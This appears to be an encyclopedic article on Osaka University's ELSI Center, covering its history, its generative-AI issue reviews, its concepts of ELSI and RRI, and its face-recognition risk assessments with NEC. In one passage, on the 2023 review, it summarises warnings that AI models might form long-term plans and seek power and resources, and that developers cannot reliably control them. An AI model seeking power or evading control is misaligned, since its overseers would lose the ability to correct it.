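# Osaka University's ELSI Center and its research on AI ethics and governance

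## The centre, its director and its approach to new technology

The Research Center on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues, or ELSI Center, is a research institute at Osaka University in Japan. Its staff study the questions that a new technology raises beyond engineering, such as whether it breaks the law, whom it treats unfairly, who is responsible for any damage, and whether the public will accept it. The university opened the centre in April 2020 under Atsuo Kishimoto, an economist by training who had spent much of his career assessing the risks of chemicals. AI is the only technology the centre mentions in the statement of purpose in its job notice, *大阪大学社会技術共創研究センター 教員公募* (2025), but its researchers also work on quantum computing, brain science, lasers and insect feed.

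The Japanese name, 社会技術共創研究センター, means roughly "research centre for the co-creation of social technology". The centre uses "social technology" to mean the know-how, tools and procedures that close the gap between a technology and society.

The centre has three divisions. The General Research Division, led by the information-law scholar Masaki Fukuda and made up mostly of lawyers, studies where ethical, legal and social issues arise and how to govern them. The Practice Research Division, led by Kishimoto, runs joint projects with scientists and companies. The Collaborative Research Division, led by Ekou Yagi, a scholar of science and technology studies, holds workshops and carries citizens' views to industry and government. In March 2025 the divisions had six, eleven and three members respectively, according to the centre's annual report, *年次報告書 2024*. Another 42 Osaka academics held second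 appointments at the centre, and 23 people were visitors. Three years earlier, the centre's *Organizational Chart* listed 18 faculty and nearly 50 affiliates and visitors, so most of the growth since then has been in affiliates and visitors.

The core staff's fields include robot law, constitutional law, the sociology of science, clinical philosophy, risk research and musicology. Kishimoto has remarked that many of them, himself included, have such complicated careers that introducing themselves is a chore.

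### How the centre began

The centre grew out of Osaka University's Institute for Datability Science, which paired researchers who held a lot of data with researchers who knew how to analyse it. Kishimoto's talk on the centre's aims, *大阪大学 社会技術共創研究センター（通称ELSIセンター）の目指していること* (2022), describes taking on the institute's projects that seemed likely to raise problems with personal data and privacy. One large government-funded programme at the institute had ten research projects, the eighth of which was for social technology. In that project, a team from the humanities and social sciences worked alongside AI and sensing researchers, drafting data-management policy and helping with research ethics review, in which a committee must approve a study before it starts. The new centre extended this work from data to every field of science.

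In September 2019 the institute began joint research with the advertising company Dentsu. Kishimoto's slides on the centre's history, *ELSIセンター 概要説明・これまでの歩み*, start the timeline with this project. In February 2020 Dentsu's online magazine ran an article with a headline about whether data business was possible without attention to ELSI. Meanwhile, the university's research administrators drew up lists of Osaka academics who might want to do ELSI research and of holders of large grants who might need it.

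The centre opened during the pandemic. Its members met in person once, at the start of April 2020, and then worked almost entirely online. By June they had published a paper with ten points to consider about contact-tracing apps, which they presented at the Japan National Press Club on 31 August. The paper was number 4 in ELSI NOTE, the centre's series of free reports, mostly in Japanese. The series had reached number 67 by February 2026, according to the list on the centre's home page.

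The parent institute took the name D3 Center in autumn 2024. The three Ds stand for digital design, datability and decision intelligence. Kishimoto heads its social technology division, according to Osaka University D3 Center's *共通ELSI Webサイト*. NII's *Kishimoto Atsuo 岸本 充生*, an entry in a national database of researchers, lists him as a professor at both centres in 2026.

### ELSI before Osaka

The acronym ELSI is thirty years older than the centre. On 1 October 1988 the molecular biologist James Watson, newly in charge of the US Human Genome Project, told reporters that 3% of the project's research money should go to studying its ethical, legal and social implications. *第12回 ELSIとデジタル立憲主義* (2026), an essay on digital constitutionalism in webあかし, a Japanese publisher's online magazine, describes the announcement. People were surprised that a science project would fund research that might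 slow it down.

The programme began in 1990 and is run by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Congress later set its share at 5% or more of the institute's budget for outside research. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) gives the amount for fiscal 2023 as $23.53 million. This was a very large sum for scholars in the humanities. From 2004 the programme also paid for research centres at several universities. Kishimoto credits it with helping to bring about the US law against genetic discrimination, which addressed an early fear that employers and insurers would use people's genomes against them. American funders then applied the same arrangement to nanotechnology and brain science.

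Europeans adopted the idea as ELSA, with "aspects" in place of "implications", and from 2011 shifted their emphasis to responsible research and innovation, or RRI. The best-known definition comes from René von Schomberg, who long worked on science policy at the European Commission. He defines RRI as a transparent process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another and consider whether an innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Practitioners should try to foresee consequences, reflect on their own assumptions, include those affected and change course in response. Scholars still disagree about whether RRI replaces ELSI or is one way of doing it.

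In Japan, ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) appeared in research policy well before funding for them did. The government sets research priorities in a series of Basic Plans, and the third, for 2006 to 2010, had a section on dealing with these issues responsibly. According to the webあかし essay, the plans kept up that emphasis through the fifth and have given the subject less space since. The sixth did, however, introduce the idea of "comprehensive knowledge" joining the sciences and the humanities. Hishiyama (2022), in *科学技術政策におけるELSIの拡大*, sees ELSI as a natural fit with this idea because it is a main subject of humanities research. The Cabinet adopted the current *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画* (2026) on 27 March 2026.

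For most of this period, though, Japanese ELSI work happened inside the life sciences, where people used the term to mean bioethics or everything that was not technical. Scholars typically did it as a sideline, by sitting on a committee and giving an opinion. Until recently, Kishimoto could find almost no dedicated research programmes or centres. Around 2020, the public funder RISTEX opened RInCA, a programme for both ELSI and RRI research, and Osaka opened its centre. Other universities followed, and the webあかし essay calls this an "ELSI boom". Chuo University in Tokyo has an ELSI centre, and Yokohama National University has an ELSI research hub. In March 2025, Osaka held a two-day "ELSI University Summit" with Chuo's centre and a workshop for young ELSI researchers with Hiroshima University's centre for co-creation science.

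Life scientists were already familiar with ELSI and had reason to wonder why anyone would start again with it. Kishimoto answers that Osaka's approach differs because it applies ELSI to any technology and treats ethical, legal and social issues separately.

Critics of the American programme said that it had little to show for the money, and that scholars whose job was to criticise had grown too close to the scientists who paid them, which some mocked as "ELSIfication". A philosopher paid by a big science project is badly placed to say that it should stop. Kishimoto accepts that conflicts of interest come with ELSI research and says that researchers must keep the problem constantly in mind. While Osaka was planning the centre, a similar worry came up, that the humanities would end up as servants of the sciences. He replied that nothing is gained if no scientist listens, so one should play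 the servant and use that position to bring in the values of the humanities, far enough to influence the direction of the work. This seems a sensible way to get involved, but it doesn't address the critics' concern, because it gives the centre's researchers no standing to halt a project.

### What Kishimoto brought from risk science

Kishimoto received a doctorate in economics from Kyoto University in 1998 and then worked in government laboratories. From 2001 he was at the chemical risk centre of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), where he assessed the risks of chemicals and analysed the economics of environmental, safety and health regulation, according to the University of Tokyo's *岸本 充生 Atsuo KISHIMOTO*. This involves estimating how much harm a substance does and whether a proposed limit is worth its cost. He later worked on nanomaterials. In 2014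 he moved to the University of Tokyo's school of public policy and widened his subject to risks of all kinds. In 2017 he moved to Osaka, where he turned to big data and biometrics.

The common theme is regulatory science, the work of getting from scientific findings to rules. In *科学と政策の間をつなぐために*, a talk that used food safety, seawalls and nuclear plants as cases, Kishimoto (2020) argued that officials should stop pretending that science has settled a question when it hasn't, and stop falling back on "we don't know" or a bare political decision. He said they should explain to the public the steps from the findings to the decision, which he called the crux of risk communication.

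In another talk that year, *科学技術イノベーションとエマージングリスク*, Kishimoto (2020) placed ELSI within what the physicist Alvin Weinberg had called "trans-science", meaning questions that one can put to science but that science cannot answer. Kishimoto divided these questions into two groups. Regulatory science already dealt with those about safety and security. The rest were ethical, legal and social, and would require the kind of normative analysis and empirical observation done in the humanities and social sciences. He uses the term "social technology" for the work that addresses both groups.

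So the centre inherited a way of working as well as a subject. A regulatory impact assessment estimates the effects of a rule before regulators adopt it. A privacy impact assessment, another of Kishimoto's listed research interests at Osaka University, does the same for a data system before launch. Cost-benefit analysis also influenced his test for what is socially permissible, which requires both that the risk to society and to the people who supply the data is small enough and that the system does some good.

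### Ethics, law and public opinion

The centre began from two ways in which new technology goes wrong in Japan. The first is public backlash, known in Japanese as *enjō* ("going up in flames"). A company launches a service, often one that uses personal data, and the public criticises the company even though its lawyers had cleared the service.

The second failure is the reverse. Kishimoto (2025) describes it as the "what if something happens?" problem in *社会技術としてのELSI対応*, slides from the summit with Chuo University. Managers ask what the ministries think and what their competitors are doing. Someone notices a resemblance to a project that recently drew a public backlash. Someone else has heard that other countries or international bodies are starting to draft guidelines, and asks staff to gather information on them. The firm suspends development until everything is clear-cut, which may never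 happen for a new technology. According to Kishimoto, both failures occur because nobody in the company knows how to work through the gap between the technology and society.

His model for doing so starts by distinguishing what is technically possible from what is socially permissible. To decide what is permissible, firms have so far looked to the law, through their legal departments and past court rulings, or to public opinion, through their public relations departments. Neither works well for new technology, because legislators revise rules far more slowly than engineers change the technology (the "pacing problem"), and public opinion about unfamiliar things swings. Kishimoto therefore turns to ethics, by which he means the norms that people in a society ought to be able to rely on. These norms are fairly stable, and the law ideally rests on them.

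Separating ethical, legal and social issues also helps a firm identify what kind of problem it has. A product that is legal but falls short ethically or socially is likely to provoke a backlash. Other products are acceptable to society but are prohibited by law or were not anticipated when the law was written, as happened in Japan with home-sharing, Uber, drones and self-driving cars. In the past, a firm in the second situation would have given up. Kishimoto thinks it should gather evidence and lobby to change the rules, and propose ethical principles where none exist yet.

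Kishimoto also makes a legal argument. Japan's personal information law used to consist mostly of formal rules that a firm could check itself against. Since a 2020 amendment, it has also forbidden using personal information in ways that might encourage illegal or unjust acts, and a firm cannot use a checklist to settle what counts as unjust. Courts would normally work that out case by case, but a developer about to launch has no cases to consult. Kishimoto therefore says the developer must assess the risks before launch, take countermeasures, and then show that no ethically unacceptable risk remains, which is what he means by social technology in practice.

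He compares other fields with medicine, where a new drug goes through ethics review, clinical trials, official approval and monitoring after sale. Outside medicine, universities and companies are only now introducing ethics review for research, and it does not cover teaching or administration. So a university or city can roll out an AI system on its students or residents with fewer safeguards than it would need for a small experiment on them.

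Two parts of the model seem less secure. First, Kishimoto calls the three-way division rough, and his example of same-sex marriage shows why. He says society has to accept the change first, then the ethical norm moves, then the law. If so, ethics, the stable element, follows social acceptance, the unstable one, over time. This matters more to anyone setting rules for decades than to a firm planning a launch within a year. Second, the developer assesses its own technology. Kishimoto (2024), in *社会技術共創研究センターのご紹介と趣旨説明*, adds third-party certification, algorithm audits and panels of external experts to the list of what social technology needs. But the model sets no threshold for unacceptable risk, and a company that wants to go ahead has an interest in where that threshold falls.

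Kishimoto says that an ELSI team would ideally accompany every research project from its earliest stage, though he concedes that this is hard to arrange. At a symposium in December 2019, he listed five misconceptions that get in the way: that ELSI work involves no real research, that it can wait until a product is nearly ready, that scientists can leave it to the humanities, that it obstructs innovation, and that the legal part matters most.

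### Teaching

The centre treats training as a shared function of its three divisions. It aims to produce "ELSI human resources", people who understand ethical, legal and social issues and can act on them in research and development. Kishimoto said in 2022 that what such people need to know was still under discussion.

The most formal offering is a graduate minor in science, technology and ELSI, which Osaka students have been able to take alongside their main degree since 2023. The university's Center for the Study of Co\* Design runs it, and ELSI Center staff help to teach the two introductory courses, one on theory and one on practice. In October 2022 the centre launched an online course that introduces businesspeople to ELSI, with a focus on data use. An industrial technology institute in Tottori prefecture has since used the course videos to train its own staff. The centre's annual report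 to March 2025 has no enrolment figures for the minor or the online course, so their reach is hard to judge.

The teachers also use the Moral IT Deck, a set of cards for assessing the impact of a technology, in classes and workshops. High-school students learn about the subject through SEEDS, Osaka University's programme for talented teenagers. In August 2024 Kishimoto lectured them on what it takes for society to accept a new technology, and in September Yagi and colleagues led a workshop on several perspectives on decarbonisation. At a session that November, staff of the Lake Biwa Museum worked in groups to identify the ethical, legal and social issues a museum's activities might raise.

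About 188 of the university's staff and students took part in a training session on unconscious bias, in which Kishimoto spoke about diversity and inclusion in the rollout of new technologies. This is the only course with a published attendance figure.

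## Reviews and conceptual work on generative AI

The centre's staff have published much of their work on generative AI (models that produce text or images on request) in ELSI NOTE, a series that has averaged about one note a month since April 2020. Notes do not have to go through a journal, so they can come out while their subjects are still news. In slides for a forum, Osaka University ELSI Center (2024) says it expects to make the results and process of its joint research with companies public, and lists ELSI NOTE, its website and public events as outlets.

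The Osaka University ELSI Center's *ELSI NOTE* series has a loose format. Notes 41 to 50 include a review of quantum technology, a translation of a British regulatory report and a survey of primary-school pupils' views on insect feed. The next ten include a comparison of how Nintendo launched the Switch 2 in Japan and the United States.

In its 2020 note on contact-tracing apps, the centre listed points to consider while the technology was still new. It did this again on a larger scale after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

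### The 2023 reviews

*生成AI（Generative AI）の倫理的・法的・社会的課題（ELSI）論点の概観* (Katirai, Ide and Kishimoto, 2023), published as ELSI NOTE 26, is a 37-page survey of the ethical, legal and social issues raised by generative AI. It came out on 10 April 2023 and covers events up to 31 March. The university's repository had recorded 13,607 accesses to it by February 2026. Slides from the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, a think tank, list it first among works for sorting out the issues.

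The review draws on news reports, company pages, preprints and journal articles, with 137 footnotes and no stated search method. It starts from the fact that generative AI models make new content out of what people have already made. A model can therefore repeat old errors and stereotypes, and it leaves out whatever nobody has digitised. Earlier work on AI had asked whether developers collected the training data properly, whether the algorithm was accurate and fair, and whether people used the output appropriately. The review adds the question of how a general-purpose tool affects whole sectors of society as it spreads through them.

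The part on image models is most concrete about training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that the German non-profit LAION had gathered from the internet. Outside analysts examined 12 million of the images and found that nearly half came from 100 websites, with Pinterest the largest source. The set also included medical images. Europeans could ask LAION to remove a picture, but only if it showed a person and the attached data included that person's name.

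Critics called this arrangement "data laundering" because a non-profit can collect copyrighted work for research and a company can then build a product on it without paying. By contrast, two American law scholars cited in the paper think developers should be free to train on copyrighted work because, they argue, broader data makes systems safer and fairer. In Japan, a 2018 amendment to the copyright law already allows the use of works for "information analysis", which covers machine learning.

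Whether the output infringes copyright is a harder question. If a human artist's picture closely resembles an earlier one, it matters whether the artist had access to the earlier work. A court could perhaps treat an image's presence in the training data as access. The authors leave open whether the output might escape an infringement claim altogether if the image was never in the training data.

Much of the difficulty with text models is that outsiders can't see what went into them. OpenAI withheld the size, data and training method of GPT-4, its newest model at the time, citing competition and safety. About 93% of the text used to train the earlier GPT-3 was in English. Kenyan workers had labelled abusive text for OpenAI's filters for under $2 an hour, and the work was so distressing that their employer ended the contract eight months early. According to the paper, Google's and Microsoft's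 chatbots had also begun citing each other, so one could repeat the other's mistakes.

The last part covers reactions in education, marketing, academic publishing, journalism, entertainment, the courts and medicine. These reactions differed even within a sector. *Nature* let researchers use a language model if they disclosed it, while *Science* banned AI-generated text unless an editor had agreed. A judge in Colombia asked ChatGPT legal questions and recorded the exchange in a court document. Two doctors proposed using ChatGPT to draft hospital discharge summaries, and *The Lancet Digital Health* then pointed out that their sample summary contained information ChatGPT had not been given.

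The paper does not rank these issues, and it ends with what governments and campaigners were doing rather than a general recommendation. It shows signs of haste, such as dating a Stanford poll on students' use of ChatGPT to January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out.

Both the image part and the text part of the note have a section on "risks arising from advanced AI systems". These sections discuss whether AI art democratises art or threatens artists, whether one private company should hold the details of such an influential technology, and a US senator's mistaken belief that ChatGPT had taught itself chemistry. Catastrophic misuse and loss of control come up only in summaries of two documents by other people. In the first, a safety report on GPT-4 called a "system card", OpenAI warned that such models could make information about weapons easier to get, that powerful models might form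 long-term plans and seek power and resources, and that competition could lower safety standards. The second is the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause training of anything stronger than GPT-4 for six months, partly because developers could not reliably control what they were building. The note does not assess the concerns raised in either document.

They warned readers that things might look quite different within a week, and much of the note did date quickly, though its questions about training data, copyright and bias have dated less. It ends with the news that Italy's data-protection authority had just forced ChatGPT offline in Italy. The service was back on 28 April, less than three weeks after the note appeared, according to *ChatGPT等のLLM、生成AIに関する国の政策の動向について(国外編)* (2023) by the online marketplace company Mercari. The European Parliament, still debating the EU's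 AI Act in March, adopted its version on 14 June. A tip for professors to set essays on events after 2021, which ChatGPT then had no information about, stopped working once chatbots could search the web.

The second edition, *生成AIの倫理的・法的・社会的課題(ELSI)論点の概観* (ELSI NOTE 30; Kishimoto, Katirai and Ide, 2023), came out on 5 September, within five months of the first. It covers April to August 2023, concentrates on policy around the world, and at 67 pages is nearly twice as long. It has been accessed less often than the first edition, with 2,811 accesses by February 2026. Notes 41 to 60 include no further edition, and the centre's writing on generative AI has moved to narrower subjects. That is understandable given the work involved, but it means the centre's general surveys have not been updated since 2023.

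### Image generators

Katirai, Ide and Kishimoto extended the material on images with two computer scientists from Osaka's datability institute. Their paper appeared in *AI and Ethics* in 2024, after a preprint by Katirai, Garcia and colleagues (2023), *Situating the social issues of image generation models*. They thought earlier researchers had looked either at the technology or at its social effects, and wanted to show where each problem arises in the making and use of a model.

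They divide a model's life into four phases: acquiring data, designing the model, deploying it, and using the images. They examine seven groups of issues across these phases: data, intellectual property, bias, privacy, and the effects on the informational, cultural and natural environments. Bias, for example, starts in pictures scraped from the web and enters the model during training. People who rate the model's output can add their own biases. At deployment, a developer may secretly rewrite users' prompts to get more varied faces. Users then post the images online, where the next model's developers may collect them.

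Following a problem through the phases also shows that fixing one issue can worsen another. OpenAI's researchers found that filtering sexualised pictures out of training data led the model to generate fewer images of women in response to neutral prompts. "Machine unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data from a model, may help with privacy and copyright but worsen the portrayal of minorities. Katirai and colleagues therefore recommend checking how any remedy affects the other clusters. They provide a blank grid of phases and issues for assessors to fill in during risk assessments.

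They also call for regulation that covers all seven clusters, because ethics led by researchers can achieve only a limited amount. This goes further than Kishimoto's model, in which developers assess their own technology. In their view, policymakers had paid a lot of attention to data and intellectual property but much less to the natural environment.

Their main conclusion is that image generators carry risks comparable in severity to those of large language models. The reasons are plausible: people tend to believe pictures, a copied picture is easier to recognise than a copied style of prose, and a stereotype can appear in the background of an image as well as in its subject. The environment is the only cluster where they think language models may be worse. Two estimates in ELSI NOTE 26 are consistent with this, at about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide for developing the first Stable Diffusion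 and 552 tonnes for training GPT-3.

But the paper doesn't measure severity. The team searched by hand, followed references from one paper to the next, shared what they found with each other, and stopped when new reading seemed to add no new themes. They say the review is not exhaustive. A review like this can show that researchers have raised a concern and what any tests of it found, but not how often a harm happens outside the laboratory or which of seven harms deserves attention first. It will also miss problems that nobody has written about yet. The same limits apply to the 2023 notes, which rely more on journalism. Such work may be enough for a company or ministry that needs a checklist of things to look into, but one deciding whether to go ahead with a particular system would need evidence about that system.

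### Generative AI in schools and universities

In *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an invited journal paper about education in Japan, Kishimoto (2025) argues that earlier systems only analysed pupils, whereas pupils actively use generative AI chatbots, which increases both the potential benefits and the risks.

When software analyses pupils, people who write school rules mainly have to consider what data the school collects and what it infers from it. Once pupils use the software themselves, the rules' writers also have to consider what pupils type in, whether they believe false answers and whether they still do the work. Kishimoto follows a model's development from training data to output, identifying bias, invented answers, privacy breaches and copyright infringement, and then asks what teaching, learning and schools are for.

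Kishimoto proposes that education authorities use purchasing guidelines and a system of pledges to influence AI companies, that institutions write their own policies, and that teachers and students get training in AI. The purchasing guidelines seem the strongest of these measures, since suppliers have a commercial reason to comply.

Two notes from 2025 cover education. *生成AIの教育への導入のELSI(倫理的・法的・社会的課題)を考えるための国内外ケース集* (No. 57; Wakabayashi and Kishimoto, 2025) is a 22-page collection of Japanese and foreign cases of generative AI in education for readers to think through. *Practice and ELSI of AI in Global Higher Education Admissions* (No. 62; Li, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) covers university admissions around the world. When a university uses AI to sort applications, the system analyses people, as in older uses of AI, and applicants could lose a place as a result.

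### What "ELSI" and "RRI" mean

Takuto Enomoto, a philosopher of science and information at the centre, thinks the dispute over how responsible research and innovation (RRI) relates to ELSI arises partly because people use both terms in several ways. This analysis first appeared in an English preprint, Enomoto (2024), *Engineering the concept of ELSI and RRI*. A history of RRI in European policy followed as ELSI NOTE 45, Enomoto (2024), *RRI概念の発展小史*, part of joint research with PwC Consulting. ELSI NOTE 56, Enomoto (2025), *ELSI／RRI概念を工学する*, gives the full argument in Japanese.

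The method is "conceptual engineering", which means designing a concept to do a job, as an engineer designs a tool, instead of hunting for its one true meaning. Enomoto finds three senses of "ELSI":

- the issues themselves, meaning every problem of a technology that is not technical;
- the general activity of working on those issues, as when someone speaks of "doing ELSI";
- the particular programmes that American and European funders ran from 1990 into the 2000s.

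Distinguishing ELSI issues from ELSI programmes resolves some disagreements. Ethicists and lawyers who complain that they have always studied ELSI mean the issues, whereas people who call ELSI out of date mean the old programmes. Those programmes can be out of date while the issues remain as pressing as ever.

RRI has two strands. One is a list of "keys", the topics on which the European Commission wanted to measure progress: gender, science education, public engagement, open access and ethics. Governance was also on the list until 2015, when the Commission moved it to a different level because its advisers found it hard to turn into a work programme. Officials had taken the keys from a funding programme that predated RRI. The other strand consists of four "dimensions" that the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe and colleagues proposed in 2013: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.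 Some scholars combine the two lists into nine elements. Enomoto objects that the keys are targets and so belong to a different level from the dimensions, which are attitudes to work with.

This leads to a general definition of RRI as work on ELSI issues carried out with attitudes A(n₁, …, nᵢ) and centred on targets T(m₁, …, mₖ). A project must have all the attitudes, which are joined by "and", but can concentrate on some of the targets, which are joined by "or". Filling in the four dimensions and five keys gives the European version of RRI, and leaving both brackets empty gives ELSI as a general activity. This definition makes RRI narrower than ELSI, although many writers describe RRI as the broader idea.

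Enomoto left the brackets open so that the definition could cover other countries. Researchers have described a top-down form of RRI in the Netherlands funded by public and private capital, a grassroots form in Malawi centred on livelihoods, and a mixture of the two in Brazil. The Malawian projects might not count as RRI by the European standard. Japan's quantum strategy mentions neither ELSI nor RRI, but Enomoto argues that it qualifies under the new definition.

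The quantum example shows that me-too labelling is a real danger, because if a government may choose the attitudes itself, almost any strategy with some stated values could pass as RRI. The definition helps people compare projects, but they need another standard to judge whether a given set of attitudes is good enough.

### Objections to the concept

The webあかし essay on digital constitutionalism, which relies on Enomoto's distinctions, also raises concerns about the breadth of the term. If ELSI covers everything non-technical, researchers need to spell out what ethical, legal and social studies are each supposed to contribute. Otherwise a developer can commission vaguely defined ELSI research and use it to dodge responsibility for introducing the technology into society.

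Some Japanese scholars of science and technology studies object to the role that the term ELSI gives them. They argue that government policy treats ELSI as a set of extra problems for the humanities and social sciences to clear away so that innovation can go smoothly. This, they say, lets scientists leave such matters to others and makes the scholars service providers with little say over what gets built. An article from Tokyo University of Science concedes that the concept came from politics and the need to secure research money, not from a scholarly problem, and that some humanities researchers dislike it for that reason. But it argues that ELSI work has its own appeal because it reunites ethics, law and sociology, which had drifted into separate disciplines.

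Enomoto answers the complaint about "extra" problems by arguing that responsible research should already include ethical and social questions. The distinction between technical and non-technical problems may therefore be becoming less useful, which Enomoto would welcome. This is an attractive ideal, but it doesn't describe most laboratories today. Like Kishimoto's advice to play the servant, it also leaves open who decides when the scientists and the ELSI researchers disagree.

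The webあかし essay, published in November 2026, takes up that problem. It suggests that certain scientific projects should go ahead only if research is also done on their non-technical issues, and sets out what anyone designing such a rule would have to decide. They would have to choose which projects it covers, and the essay mentions effects on basic rights, irreversible consequences and the degree of uncertainty as possible criteria. They would also have to decide which issues the researchers should study and with what attitudes, how to fund and organise the work so that it stays independent, and whether outsiders should evaluate it. Finally, they would have to decide whether the researchers may only point out a problem or can make the scientists change the plan or stop.

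The last question matters most for the charge of dodging responsibility, since a company risks little by paying for advice it is free to ignore. The centre's own reviews are not binding, and the 2023 notes dealt mostly with products already on sale. The essay leaves the answers open and adds that a legal duty would itself need justification, stronger for some forms than for others.

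## Risk assessments and joint research with companies

In November 2013 the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a Japanese government research institute, announced an experiment in Osaka's main station building. It planned to film passers-by with about 90 cameras and follow each person from one camera to the next to work out how crowds moved, which might help staff guide people out in a disaster. In an interview with Inui (2023) for a magazine for university managers, Kishimoto used this case to explain why companies need ELSI work.

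According to NICT's *大規模複合施設におけるICT技術の利用実証実験概要*, the institute would start the experiment at night with a few dozen volunteers and then film ordinary passengers on up to 84 days a year. Software would turn each face into a set of measurements and match them between cameras to log the person's route. It would delete the images within ten seconds, the measurements by the next morning and the routes within about a week. The railway company would get only head counts.

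According to NICT's chronology of the dispute, citizens' groups called long-term filming without consent a serious violation of rights, and members of the public asked for a proper explanation. NICT postponed the experiment in March 2014, a month before it was due to start, though Kishimoto calls this a cancellation.

A committee of legal and computing experts then reviewed the plan. Kishimoto sums up its verdict as no legal problem but far too little explanation and publicity. In its report, *調査報告書* (2014), the committee found no breach of people's rights over their own image, partly because the images would exist only briefly. Besides better publicity, it wanted NICT to give people a way to avoid the cameras, since passengers can hardly avoid the building. NICT had arranged for Osaka University to be its research partner for the volunteer stage.

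### The university's own cameras

In December 2023 Osaka University and the electronics company NEC announced that students and staff would be able to open doors using face recognition. The university wanted to end problems with lost cards, failed magnetic strips and handwritten key ledgers. Use would be voluntary, and card keys would keep working. The trial began in June 2024 at 27 sites, making it the largest such trial at a Japanese university.

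In slides on the ELSI Center's work, Kishimoto admits that its staff learned of the system from the press release. No ethics committee had to review it, because ethics review doesn't cover administration. Kishimoto suspects that AI and other digital systems are often introduced this way, without people noticing.

The centre contacted the university's digitisation office, which then asked it for a risk assessment. About ten people, with backgrounds ranging from ethics and economics to pharmacy, worked on the assessment from January to March 2024. Kishimoto, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) describe each step in *大阪大学における全学DX推進施策のリスクアセスメント* (ELSI NOTE 43).

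They first decided that an assessment was worth the time and money because the system was new to the university, used face photographs and would operate in places that many outsiders visit. They left out cybersecurity, which others were handling, and uses that the university was considering for later, such as library loans and class attendance. They said that each new use should get its own check.

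The assessment then covered the flow of data. A user reads the privacy policy, agrees to it and uploads a photograph, which goes to a university server and NEC's cloud service. At the door, a camera takes a new picture, software compares it with the stored one, and the lock opens if the match is close enough. The system deletes the picture taken at the door after about two weeks.

Besides students and staff, the team's list of people affected included children at the campus nursery and their parents, canteen workers, contractors, neighbours, applicants sitting entrance exams and hospital patients. The method also has a list of things users may want to protect: health and safety, property, privacy and other rights, dignity, freedom, time, convenience and relationships with other people.

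Each member then wrote down possible harms, noting who would suffer them and what they threatened. This produced 57 risks (the counts in the note's table add up to 58), which the team merged into 13 categories. Twenty-one of the original risks went into a single category, fears and misunderstandings due to poor explanation. For example, people might think the university was watching them or that their cards no longer worked. Other categories included false matches, impersonation, bystanders caught in the picture, and consent that people gave only because their colleagues had.

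The team scored each risk from 1 to 4 for severity and from 1 to 4 for likelihood. They took the worst case they could reasonably imagine, assuming that card keys stayed available. For mental distress, the levels were as follows:

| Level | Severity | Likelihood (share of people) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Irreparable harm | 50% or more |
| 3 | Harm that needs treatment | 10% or more |
| 2 | Temporary harm | 1% or more |
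| 1 | Slight discomfort | Under 1% |

They multiplied the two numbers. The university had to act on a risk if the product was 8 or more, should act where possible if it was 3 to 6, and could leave the risk alone if it was 1 or 2. Kishimoto's general model has no such threshold.

Before countermeasures, four of the 13 risks scored 8 or more, eight scored from 3 to 6 and one scored 2 or less. The team then asked the digitisation office what it had already done and proposed 12 measures. If the university carried out all of them, no risk would score 8 or more.

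Two of the higher risks at the start were that the university would introduce the system without consulting or telling people, and that consent would not be valid. The team expected briefings to reduce both risks sharply. To protect consent, they also proposed that departments have no targets for staff registration, since managers with a target would pressure people to register. The risk from false matches fell because users the camera didn't recognise could still use a card, and signs at the door would explain the system. Keeping entry logs for less time reduced the risk of collecting too much data.

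Kishimoto and colleagues concluded that the university could probably accept the system's risks. The university held an online briefing, where the centre presented the assessment, but it had already planned to keep the card keys. The note came out as the trial was starting and does not record which other measures the university adopted. The centre has met the digitisation team every two weeks since then. It also looked for risks in the university's digital identity cards and commented on the terms of use before the cards launched in January 2025.

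Under this scoring, an irreparable harm that affected just under 1% of users would score only 4, so the university would have to reduce it only "where possible". With 20,000 users, that could be almost 200 people. A team would presumably notice this and overrule the score, but the decision would then depend on the team's judgement.

The lower scores after countermeasures are also predictions. A briefing makes consent more valid only if people attend it and feel free to refuse, which the university could find out by asking them. The authors say they could list only the risks they could imagine, and that another assessment after launch is essential. The centre's annual report to March 2025 lists no such assessment. The assessors were all from the centre. The only outside people the note describes them interviewing were from the digitisation office, although one of the 13 risks was failure to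 consult those affected.

Even so, the exercise got the university to examine a system that no rule required it to examine, and to publish the reasoning.

### NEC's guide to face recognition

The scoring method came from a joint project with NEC that began in July 2022. Osaka University and NEC's *大阪大学社会技術共創研究センターとNEC、顔認証技術を題材とした倫理的・法的・社会課題(ELSI)に関する共同研究を開始* (2022) describes the project as the industry's first ELSI research on public acceptance of face recognition.

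By March 2023 they had a guide of ten questions. These cover whether the service needs face recognition at all, whether it collects only the data it needs, how accurate it is, whether it is biased, what happens to someone it fails to recognise, and whether people who can't or won't use it are treated fairly. Because NEC often sells its technology to another company that runs the service, the guide also covers whether the two have discussed the risks. NEC has a longer version for its own staff.

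Few of these questions have a yes or no answer, so the team added the risk scores, which show how close a service comes to a yes. They based the procedure on an international standard for privacy impact assessment. They finished a prototype in December 2023, a month before the campus assessment began, and NEC started trying out the guide and the method in its face-recognition business in April 2024.

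The project ran until March 2025. The centre's annual report for that year records the start of the trial but no results. The most useful result would be how often NEC's staff answered no to the first question, since that answer is the most likely to lose NEC a sale.

### Expo 2025

Kishimoto faced a much larger test at Expo 2025, the world's fair held in Osaka from April to October 2025. He sat on the organisers' expert panel on data use, which designed a "Value and Privacy Impact Assessment" (VPIA). *大阪・関西万博における責任あるデータ利活用の試みとしての“VPIA”* (Kishimoto, 2025, ELSI NOTE 65) gives the assessment's history.

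The panel wanted to improve how consent works, because people press "agree" without reading. In an earlier survey by Kishimoto and colleagues, 70% of respondents who did not work with data said they didn't check privacy policies. Ordinary privacy impact assessments are also long and hard to read, and they don't evaluate the benefits of a service. The panel therefore added "value", in keeping with Kishimoto's view that a system must do some good as well as carry little risk. It considered dropping "privacy" from the name, but some members thought that would look like hiding the risks.

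Thirteen Osaka students discussed the plan at a workshop in July 2022. They wanted to know who had judged a use of data to be safe, and said they would trust reviewers like themselves. The organisers later appointed five reviewers to cover the viewpoints of users, ELSI, young people, other countries and data sharing.

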